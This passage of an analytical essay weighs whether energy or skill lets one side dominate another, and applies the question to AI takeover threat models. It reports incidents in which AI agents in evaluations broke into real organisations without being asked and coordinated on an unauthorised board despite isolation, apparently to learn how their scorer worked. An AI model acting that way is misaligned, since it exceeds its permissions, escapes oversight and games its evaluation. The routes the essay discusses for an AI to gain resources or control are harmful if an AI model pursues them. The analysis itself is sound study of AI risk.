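Lotka's most important qualification is that a limited energy supply would favour the organism that uses its share most economically. He expected the ability to tap new sources to decide a contest only where the supply could grow and the competitors were equally economical. Getting more out of a fixed supply is a kind of skill, so Lotka's principle supports both the energy argument and the optimisation argument.

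### Odum's pulley and White's law

The ecologist Howard T. Odum developed Lotka's idea into the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that prevail maximise their intake of energy and the rate at which they put it to useful work. Odum and Richard Pinkerton, a chemical engineer, added in 1955 that power is greatest at an intermediate efficiency.

Odum liked to illustrate this with two weights hanging from a pulley. As the heavy weight *M* falls, it lifts the light weight *m*, which stores a fraction *e* = *m*/*M* of the energy released. If the pulley has no friction and the weights start from rest, the lighter weight gains energy at an average rate proportional to

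*e* × √[(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*)]

The load gains energy fastest when *e*, the fraction of the energy it stores, is about 0.62. If the heavy weight is 10 kilograms, a 9-kilogram load stores 90 per cent of the energy but rises slowly, so it gains energy only about two-thirds as fast as a 6.2-kilogram load. A 1-kilogram load rises quickly but stores very little. An organism competing with rivals might therefore do best by wasting some of its energy.

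The American anthropologist Leslie White applied similar reasoning to societies in 1943. White's law holds that, other things being equal, culture advances as people harness more energy per head or use it more efficiently:

*C* = *E* × *T*

*C* is the level of cultural development, *E* the energy harnessed per person per year and *T* the efficiency of the tools that put it to work. Suppose one society harnesses 1,000 watts per person and turns 10 per cent into useful work, while another harnesses 500 watts and turns 30 per cent. The second society gets 150 watts of useful work per person, compared with 100 in the first.

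White's law multiplies energy by the efficiency of the technology that uses it (*T*), much as the contest success function multiplies resources by skill. It is often cited as a claim about energy alone. *T* covers only part of skill in a contest, which also includes choosing where to direct the energy, such as which hill to fire a cannon at.

The law also lacks a separate way to measure *C*. If energy use is the evidence that a culture is advanced, the law is true by definition. White was describing human culture as a whole, so even a sound version of the law would not show that a society with a higher *C* could defeat one with a lower *C*.

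### Objections and tests

In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt argues that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does require every organism to have available energy, but this doesn't imply that the organism with the most energy leaves the most descendants. For example, some fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes over many generations, partly because eyes use a lot of energy.

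Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, points out that later writers often overlooked the word "available" in Lotka's principle. The sea holds an enormous amount of heat, but a fish at the same temperature as the water can't use it to do work. Sciubba thinks the principle agrees with modern theories of entropy production only under rather strict extra conditions.

A rival rule in ecology, the R\* rule, predicts that the species able to survive on the lowest level of a scarce resource will exclude all the others. Suppose one alga needs at least 2 micrograms of phosphate per litre and another needs 5. The first can keep growing until only 2 micrograms per litre are left, and the second then starves, even if it grew faster while phosphate was plentiful.

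In *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, Ju and DeAngelis (2008) test two predictions about which strategy wins a competition between plants. The R\* rule predicts the one that leaves the least nutrient in the soil, and the maximum energy principle predicts the one that captures the most energy. They report that the R\* rule has impressive support, but that nearly all of it comes from microbes. In their model of competing trees, which could divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood, the winners followed neither strategy.

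Experiments with living organisms have given Lotka some support. The ecologist John DeLong reported in 2008 that the maximum power principle predicted the outcomes of competition experiments between two species. Ghedini, Loreau and Marshall (2020), in *Community efficiency during succession*, tested a different theory. The ecologist Robert MacArthur had predicted that competition steadily reduces the energy a community wastes, which includes both resources nobody uses and energy lost to metabolism and death. They mixed six species of marine algae in each of 20 half-litre vessels and measured them weekly for ten weeks. Older communities wasted less energy than younger ones, though the decline was not steady.

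That result doesn't show whether MacArthur or Lotka was right. Light that the algae don't absorb counts as waste, so a community can reduce its waste by capturing more energy, as Lotka would expect.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to develop faster. Two of its founders, who write under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, base it on thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), they claim that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to "capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy". They see evolution as a special case of this tendency, and intelligence as a faster version that lets living things find patterns useful for getting resources. They write that their movement aims to follow the "will of the universe".

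On this view, more intelligent systems win because they are better at finding energy, which combines the energy and optimisation arguments. Beff Jezos and bayeslord welcome this outcome. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and expect intelligence to move into machines to spread to the stars.

They take the physics from Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which builds on a relation between how likely a process is to run forwards and how likely it is to run in reverse:

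P(forwards) / P(in reverse) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Δ*S* is the total entropy the process produces and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The relation compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse, and does not by itself show which of two different futures is more likely. Suppose process A has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a one-in-10³⁰ chance of reversing, while process B has a one-in-two chance of happening and a one-in-20 chance of reversing. A produces far more entropy, but B is half a million times as likely to happen.

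Even if such a tendency is real, it doesn't show what anyone should aim for. A reader of the notes compared their reasoning to that of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The notes also defend competition and variety, arguing that nobody understands complex systems well enough to control them from the top. That fits poorly with dominance, since a single agent that got its way against everyone would end the competition.

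### Biomass and energy use

If more energy and matter meant more dominance, the heaviest groups of organisms should dominate the rest. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated the mass of carbon in each group.

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) | 1 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
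| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Arthropods outweigh people by about 17 to 1, and livestock outweigh people by nearly 2 to 1. Livestock are that numerous because people breed them, and people decide when they eat and die. Plants store sunlight as chemical energy at a rate of roughly 130 terawatts, more than six times the power that humans direct, but plants do not dominate people. Neither plants nor arthropods act as a single agent, but neither do humans.

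The energy people use outside their bodies seems more relevant than the energy their bodies use. Eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, use 0.8 terawatts, or 4 per cent of the 20 terawatts that people direct. In 1971, the geologist Earl Cook estimated how energy use per person had grown, counting food, fuel and feed for working animals.

| Way of life | Watts per person |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 240 |
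| Early farming | 580 |
| Farming in north-west Europe, about 1400 | 1,260 |
| Industrial England, about 1875 | 3,700 |
| United States, about 1970 | 11,100 |

Today's world average is about 2,500 watts per person. The population before farming is uncertain, but if there were five million people, they directed a total of about 1.2 gigawatts, only a little more than the Colossus 2 data centre uses now. With that much power, people had spread to every continent except Antarctica. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas disappeared within a few thousand years of their arrival, although climate change probably contributed. Humans were therefore formidable before they had much energy, and this is among the better historical evidence for the optimisation argument.

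The spread of farming supports the energy argument. Ancient DNA shows that farmers from Anatolia replaced much of Europe's hunter-gatherer population. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the people they displaced, and there is no good reason to think they were cleverer. But farming fed many more people than hunting and gathering could on the same area of land. The farmers also knew things the hunter-gatherers didn't, such as how to store seed, so energy was not the only difference.

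Whether skill or energy came first therefore depends on the step. People needed skill to control fire, but cooked food yields more energy than raw food, which may have helped human ancestors support larger brains. Farming required knowledge of plants, and its surplus fed the specialists who later worked out how to burn coal in engines.

### The chimpanzee comparison

People who expect a superintelligence to dominate humanity often compare humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is stronger than a person of the same weight, and its body uses a similar amount of energy, but its brain is about a third the size of a human's. Perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees survive in the wild, and their future depends mostly on human decisions about logging, hunting and nature reserves. Few of the people making those decisions want to harm chimpanzees, and many only want the timber.

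The argument is that a fairly small difference in brains between humans and other apes led to an enormous difference in control, so a machine with a similar lead over humans might decide their future too. The argument rests on a single case, and humans differ from other apes in more than intelligence. Carlsmith cautions that culture, cooperation and technology may explain human dominance better than individual intelligence does.

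A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues gives his caution some support. They gave the same set of problems to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantities, and cause and effect. But the children solved about three-quarters of the social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, while the chimpanzees solved about a third.

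An individual brain can do little without the right culture. A well-known example is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of malnutrition in 1861 at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men had eaten nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently had not prepared it in the way that made it safe.

If culture explains most of the difference, a single machine that is cleverer than any one person might still not be clever enough to dominate billions of people with their accumulated knowledge. But today's AI systems learn from the written part of that knowledge, and copies of a system can share what they know far more quickly than people can.

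### Resources and victory in war

Wars are an obvious test of whether the side with more energy wins, because political scientists have records covering two centuries of them. The Correlates of War project rates each state by its average share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, soldiers and military spending. A state's capability ratio is its score divided by the combined score of both sides. If both sides were equally skilled and *m* = 1 in the contest success function, this ratio would be the state's chance of winning.

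The capability ratio predicts poorly in practice. In 2019, Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested it on the outcomes of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars and mostly end without a clear winner. The ratio did no better than random guessing, according to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to combine the same data differently, which improved the predictions by an order of magnitude. So the data did contain information about who would win, but averaging the six shares was a bad way to extract it. Energy is only a sixth of the index, so this is also a weak test of energy on its own.

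Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that counting gross resources overstates the power of large, poor countries, which need most of what they produce to feed, police and protect their own people and so have little left to fight with. He estimates net resources by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, by its GDP per person. Suppose country A produces 1,000 units with 100 people, and country B produces 500 units with 10 people. A's gross output is twice B's, but B scores higher on Beckley's measure, with 25,000 (500 × 50) against A's 10,000 (1,000 × 10). He reports that this approach predicts the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over 200 years more accurately than the usual indicators do.

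Much like White's law, this measure multiplies an amount of resources by something close to the efficiency of their use. Beckley's earlier paper, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010), examined claims that democracy, Western culture, education and good relations between soldiers and civilians make armies more effective. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), these factors stopped explaining differences in military power once he held GDP per person constant. He treated the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception.

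Stephen Biddle gives skill a much larger role in *Military Power* (2004). In his count of wars since 1900, the side with more resources won between about half and a little over 60 per cent of the time, depending on the measure. He attributes this mainly to differences in how armies use their forces. Since the First World War, firepower has destroyed troops who move in the open, so attackers have needed cover, dispersal and close coordination between infantry, artillery and tanks, and defenders have needed deep positions with reserves behind them.

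Biddle combined statistics and computer simulations with three case studies. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines on the Western Front mainly by using better tactics. Both sides had failed for years with similar weapons. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy after a huge air bombardment, with about 1,100 tanks against fewer than 400. They gained only about seven miles. The German defences were deep, and the British tanks advanced without enough infantry. Biddle argues that American technology was so devastating in the 1991 Gulf War because the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly.

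In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other, with strength measured as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces. The weaker side won 29 per cent of them, and won more often over time.

| Period | Wars won by the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12 per cent |
| 1850–1899 | 21 per cent |
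| 1900–1949 | 35 per cent |
| 1950–1998 | 55 per cent |

Arreguín-Toft's explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. When both sides fought in the same way, for example army against army, the stronger side won about three-quarters of the time. When their approaches differed, as when guerrillas avoided a conventional army, the weaker side won more than 60 per cent of the time.

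If two sides were equally skilled and *m* was 1, a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources should win 9 per cent of the time. To win 29 per cent, it would need about four times its opponent's skill. The results fit equally well if both sides are equally skilled and war is a noisy contest, with *m* at about 0.4. They could also reflect motive, because the stronger country can often survive a defeat and may commit only a small part of its forces.

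When the weaker side won, it was usually by making the stronger side withdraw. North Vietnam took control of South Vietnam, but it never had any say in how the United States was governed. The stronger side failed to dominate, much like a stronger chess player who starts without a rook and only draws. Such cases are little evidence of whether a weaker side could take over a stronger one.

None of these studies can cleanly separate energy from skill, because the two grow together. Rich countries use more energy per person and also have better schools, engineers and officers. Suppose that whenever one side has ten times the resources, it also has ten times the skill. With *m* = 1, that side would win 100 wars for every one it lost. A historian who counted only resources would conclude that a tenfold lead in resources produces odds of 100 to 1, when by itself it would produce odds of 10 to 1.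 One who counted only skill would overestimate its effect by the same amount. Holding GDP per person constant doesn't solve this, because it holds both energy and skill only partly constant.

### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

The conquests of the early sixteenth century seem to offer a better test, because a few hundred men overcame empires. Yudkowsky and Soares used them as evidence that a small advantage can be enough. Kokotajlo (2020) examines three cases in more detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, though he says he is not a historian.

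Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. If the empire had five million people, then by Cook's rates Cortés's men directed about 1/5,000 as much energy as it did. He made allies on the way, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in 1520, but he returned the next year and captured the city.

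Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, ambushed him and ruled through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, yet he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these conquests. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa. He concludes that an AI with a small share of the world's resources and only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning could occasionally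 take over.

If Kokotajlo is right about experience, the conquests are evidence that skill matters, but not that higher intelligence does, since the Spanish were presumably not born cleverer than the Aztecs. He suggests that intelligence might give an AI the same benefit as experience. That is far from certain, because the odds-chess engines became dangerous only after practising from losing positions.

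Disease is the most common objection. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed huge numbers of people, including Aztec leaders, before the final siege. A plague and a civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He can point out that Cortés took the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, and that Afonso had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso only wanted ports, a much smaller aim than conquering an empire.

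Local allies are a more serious problem for the idea that a tiny force won. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The two armies were of similar size, and the Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of their own side. Many of the allies, such as the Tlaxcalans, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, who were an old enemy. The case therefore shows a small group gaining command of other people's resources until its disadvantage had nearly gone, rather than skill overcoming a 5,000-fold disadvantage in a single battle. The Spaniards then broke their promises to these allies.

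Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is still a worrying precedent. The Aztecs' opponents could each have had a sensible reason to join him without any of them wanting Spanish rule. Kokotajlo similarly imagines people with AI advisers fighting people without them, and the advisers ending up in control.

The cases are also famous because they succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failures, but there were more than he allows. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 and failed to take it, which left the Red Sea open to his rivals' trade. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four survived despite Spanish weapons, horses and years of experience in the Caribbean.

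## What AI systems have shown about turning skill into resources

Cortés arrived in Mexico with ships, steel and 500 armed men. An AI system starts with much less. It can only send signals, and other people own the computers it runs on and pay for its electricity. To direct large amounts of energy, it would have to gain control of that energy through skill, or people would have to give it control.

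### Four routes out of a data centre

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would turn skill into resources fairly easily. They argue this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in answers to readers' questions on its website. One answer, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, compares an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They say an AI could get money and pay people to act for it, or persuade, trick or blackmail them. It could break into computers and use some of them to control robots. It could also invent technology, and they think it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory to do so.

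The examples so far are small. Several language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users demanded it back, although the model had done nothing to organise them beyond flattering them. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

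The case for expecting much more rests on how far machines could surpass people. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times as fast as a person and get through a year's thought in 53 minutes. Under Cannell's rule that power use rises in proportion to speed, such a mind would need about 100 kilowatts, so speed alone would not take much of the world's energy. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Karnofsky argues that even AI systems only as clever as people could quickly come to rival civilisation in numbers and resources.

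Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that an AI would be content to stay on its servers. *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?* points out that servers are physical, and that people with no natural interest in life underground still dig enormous pit mines to get metal.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They think this kind of argument conflates the two. They do expect AI to have large effects, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. But in passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing part of people's jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling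 it.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the two can't stay separate indefinitely, because some capabilities help a system gain power. A system that is very good at persuading bank managers may soon get a loan, whereas skill at chess brings it nothing outside chess. Narayanan and Kapoor's position therefore also depends on people limiting what AI systems can access, and on those limits holding. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, grants that benchmarks often fail to measure real-world usefulness, that reliability lags behind capability, and that organisations adopt new tools slowly where safety matters. It still argues that the essay understates how much AI could change.

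In a 2022 list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, Katja Grace explains further why a clever agent might stay weak. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge other people have accumulated and a society that lets him buy things. An AI can read much of that knowledge, and Grace guesses it would do so better than people do. But it can't own property or vote, and any wages it earns go to its owner.

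She also knows of no good reason to believe that the more intelligent party will gain even when its rival has more of everything else. This differs from the claim that whoever has more control today will have a larger share tomorrow, which could be true. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn more than people of average IQ, but only by very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year, which is far from dominance.

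Those comparisons involve single individuals, but an AI could consist of many minds. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She concludes that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to match a whole society's inventions. But by Cannell's figure of one kilowatt per mind, a site like Colossus 2 could run more than nine times as many minds as the project had workers. Those minds could supply plenty of physicists but not the builders and plant operators, and most of the project's money went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium.

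Grace herself ends cautiously. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

### Is the skill itself bought with energy?

If AI systems become more skilful only by using more electricity, we can't use their record to distinguish the energy argument from the optimisation argument. Part of their improvement does come from more computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold each year.

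The rest comes from better methods, which people usually measure by how much less computing a newer model needs to match an older one. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computing needed halved about every eight months, which means it fell nearly threefold a year. At the other extreme, Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), estimated that it fell about 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, while Scher looked at how little computing later models needed to reach a given score on tests of ability. A model can raise its test score by learning from a stronger model's answers, in which case some of the energy it appears to save was used on the stronger model.

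The contributions are easiest to compare as doublings per year.

| | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings from more computing | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Doublings from better methods | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| Total | 3.9 | 8.2 |

Electric power accounts for less of this than computing does. The power needs of the leading AI clusters double about once a year, so power contributes one doubling out of roughly four, or one out of roughly eight. More efficient chips and longer training runs make up the rest of the growth in computing. (The longer runs do use more energy, even at the same power.)

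This is fair evidence that skill can grow faster than energy use, but it is weakened because researchers find better methods by running experiments on the same machines. Many of these methods would also have helped much less without the extra computing, and some help only at a large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports tests of the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models, where they explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the period. Much of the difference came from methods that help large models far more than small ones.

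Anthropic's fixed training-code task is a cleaner case because the hardware stays the same. The company gives its model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, its best model made the code run about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, a newer model had made it run about 52 times as fast. If a machine draws the same power throughout, work that took 52 hours would take about one hour and use about a fiftieth of the energy.

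Here skill replaces energy, and by a large factor. But the figures are Anthropic's own, and the possible gain depends on how wasteful the original code was. Once a program runs about as fast as the hardware allows, more skill cannot make it another 52 times faster. The newer model may also have taken far more energy to train than its predecessor, though that energy is used only once, and thousands of people could then save energy by running the faster code.

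### Persuasion

Of the ways to turn skill into resources, persuasion is the one about which sceptics have made their clearest prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested changed people's minds more than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations matter because a person can tell a researcher that an argument was convincing without giving anything up.

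The result comes close to refuting the prediction, but donating to a good cause isn't obviously against the donor's interests, since many donors are glad they gave. Nobody has shown that an AI can persuade a power-station manager to hand over the controls, and a manager who could lose their job over it would have a much better reason to refuse than someone asked to donate a few dollars.

A threefold advantage is also small compared with the ratios in the contest models, where an agent may face opponents with thousands of times its resources. It matters because an AI can hold many conversations at once. If one canvasser can speak to 50 people a day, an AI that is three times as effective and speaks to 50,000 raises as much as 3,000 canvassers. This assumes that the thousandth conversation works as well as the first. Grace suspects that it might not, since people who meet much better advertising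 may soon develop much better resistance to it. Some people also have AI systems of their own, which might warn them.

### Other people's computers

Breaking into computers suits AI systems because it requires no physical action. AISI has built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, and has tested successive models on it. Its report *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) varied the model and the computing budget separately, much as the chess experiments varied skill and material.

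It measured the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent. Eighteen months of better models therefore increased the number of steps nearly sixfold, a much larger gain than came from ten times the budget. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of skill, because a larger model can use more energy per token.

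Neither model finished the attack in that study. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with 100 million tokens, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Even at 10 joules a token, a deliberately high guess, each attempt would have used about 280 kilowatt-hours. That is roughly the electricity a British household uses in five weeks, a trivial amount for anyone who wants to rob a company.

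No one was defending AISI's network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show how the same model would perform against an alert opponent. They are also dated, because in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber ability under its own safety framework.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, even though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

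On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had misconfigured. Some of these evaluations dated back to April. Code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

These cases show that an AI in a test can affect things outside it, contrary to an old objection, and that a large group of agents can work together without anyone organising them. The attack depended on choosing actions well, and hardly at all on energy. If each agent took a kilowatt to run, all 1,200 together would have drawn about a thousandth of the power of Colossus 2.

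METR thought the attack's main purpose was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That fits the theory of instrumental goals quite well, since information about the scorer would help an agent get a good score, and the agents crossed a boundary to look for it. But it is far from an attempt to acquire resources. To keep control of computers, an agent would have to stay hidden on them, pay for them or prevent their owners from wiping them, and breaking in tests none of those abilities. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path.

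### Money and who spends it

AI already brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales scaled up to a full year) was over $20 billion in 2025 and over $40 billion by August 2026. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

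Spending on the machines is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Industry estimates often put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity, including the chips, at $40 billion to $50 billion. If all $725 billion went on such sites, it would pay for about 15 to 18 gigawatts, less than a thousandth of the power humanity uses.

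In one sense this is the money route working on an enormous scale. AI systems do useful things, people pay for them, and the companies spend the money on more computers to run AI systems. But the systems, much like livestock, don't receive the revenue or choose how to spend it. Grace expected this when she argued that earnings would go to the owners of AI systems. A company can also use the new computers to run a different model, and usually does.

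In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on the social network X. Speculators then bought a joke cryptocurrency that the bot had promoted, and the holdings associated with the bot rose to millions of dollars. This shows that people will give money to a machine for very poor reasons, although Andy Ayrey, who created the bot, controlled its wallet.

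The line between an AI serving its owners and directing their resources may be getting less clear. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure deserves some caution, because people supervise this work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Still, an AI that decides which experiments to run is deciding how to use a good deal of electricity, even if someone else owns it.

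### Waiting for experiments

Physical constraints limit the fourth route, inventing technology, sooner than the others. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds a thousand times as fast as ours would not necessarily produce inventions a thousand times as fast. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to and from the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, and even instant travel would leave the 60 minutes spent shopping.

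They then argue that clever agents would find ways to shorten the last hour. An AI could work out from old data what a new test would show. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of a slow, reliable one, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers took the last approach with GPS satellites, which they set up to run with or without Einstein's correction to the clocks.

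General relativity is their main example of thinking in place of testing. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before the 1919 solar eclipse tested it on new data. A careful reasoner didn't need to wait for the eclipse, but did need the measurements of Mercury's orbit that astronomers had spent many years making. AlphaFold similarly learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 that laboratories had worked out over half a century. A clever agent can get more from existing data, but where nobody has made the relevant measurements, it has to arrange for someone to make them.

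The Human Genome Project, which they also cite, seems to show a smaller effect than their argument requires. Researchers expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping was done in the last two years with better equipment, so the researchers did find a way round the bottleneck. Still, many clever people working for over a decade saved about 13 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of the money.

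AI research has its own version of this problem, because its experiments need computing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers whether AI researchers could keep improving AI software rapidly when the supply of chips isn't growing. Economists often model such cases with the formula

*Y* = [½*L*^*ρ* + ½*K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the rate of progress, *L* is the amount of thinking and *K* is the amount of computing for experiments, each set to 1 today. The number *ρ* describes how easily thinking and computing can replace each other, with lower values meaning less easily. The halves give the two equal weight, which is only a convenient choice. If computing stays fixed while thinking grows, the formula gives the following rates of progress.

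| *ρ* | Progress with 1,000 times the thinking | Progress with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |

At *ρ* = 0, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. A thousandfold increase in thinking could therefore only double the speed of research or multiply it by 32, depending on *ρ*. The essay argues that thinking replaces computing more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest, and that there is a good chance computing won't slow progress until a late stage. Nobody has measured *ρ* for a laboratory staffed mostly by machines, so it is too early to be confident either way.

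Recent results fit the view that AI makes the most progress where it can check its work entirely on a computer. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. It warned that the others could contain errors. The evidence from biology is less clear. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, and a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported.

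### Chips, wires and electricians

An agent that has a good design still needs someone to build it. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists four constraints on the growth of AI in the United States: advanced chips, money, electric power and skilled tradespeople. Of these, an AI might plausibly obtain only money online, although money helps to obtain the others.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that money can expand production, since Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, earns enough to pay for new chip factories itself. For two decades, data centre builders also saved time by reusing power equipment from old steel mills and car factories, and the first data centre Google operated stood across from a former aluminium plant. But once the spare equipment runs out, suppliers have to build more factories, which takes time however much customers are willing to pay.

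People who expect a superintelligence to remove these constraints seldom work out how long it would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI systems might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AI workers, and then estimating the time and resources required. The only public example it identifies is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double on a scale of weeks.

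If each doubling took a month, the roughly fourteen doublings between a single large site and the human energy supply would take a little over a year, making energy a very weak constraint. However, the estimate assumes an economy that already has abundant robots, and a newly built AI would first have to obtain them or persuade people to build them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI may get robots without persuading anyone, because companies will put AI systems in charge of them for their own reasons, and the longer AI takes to become very clever, the more robots will already exist.

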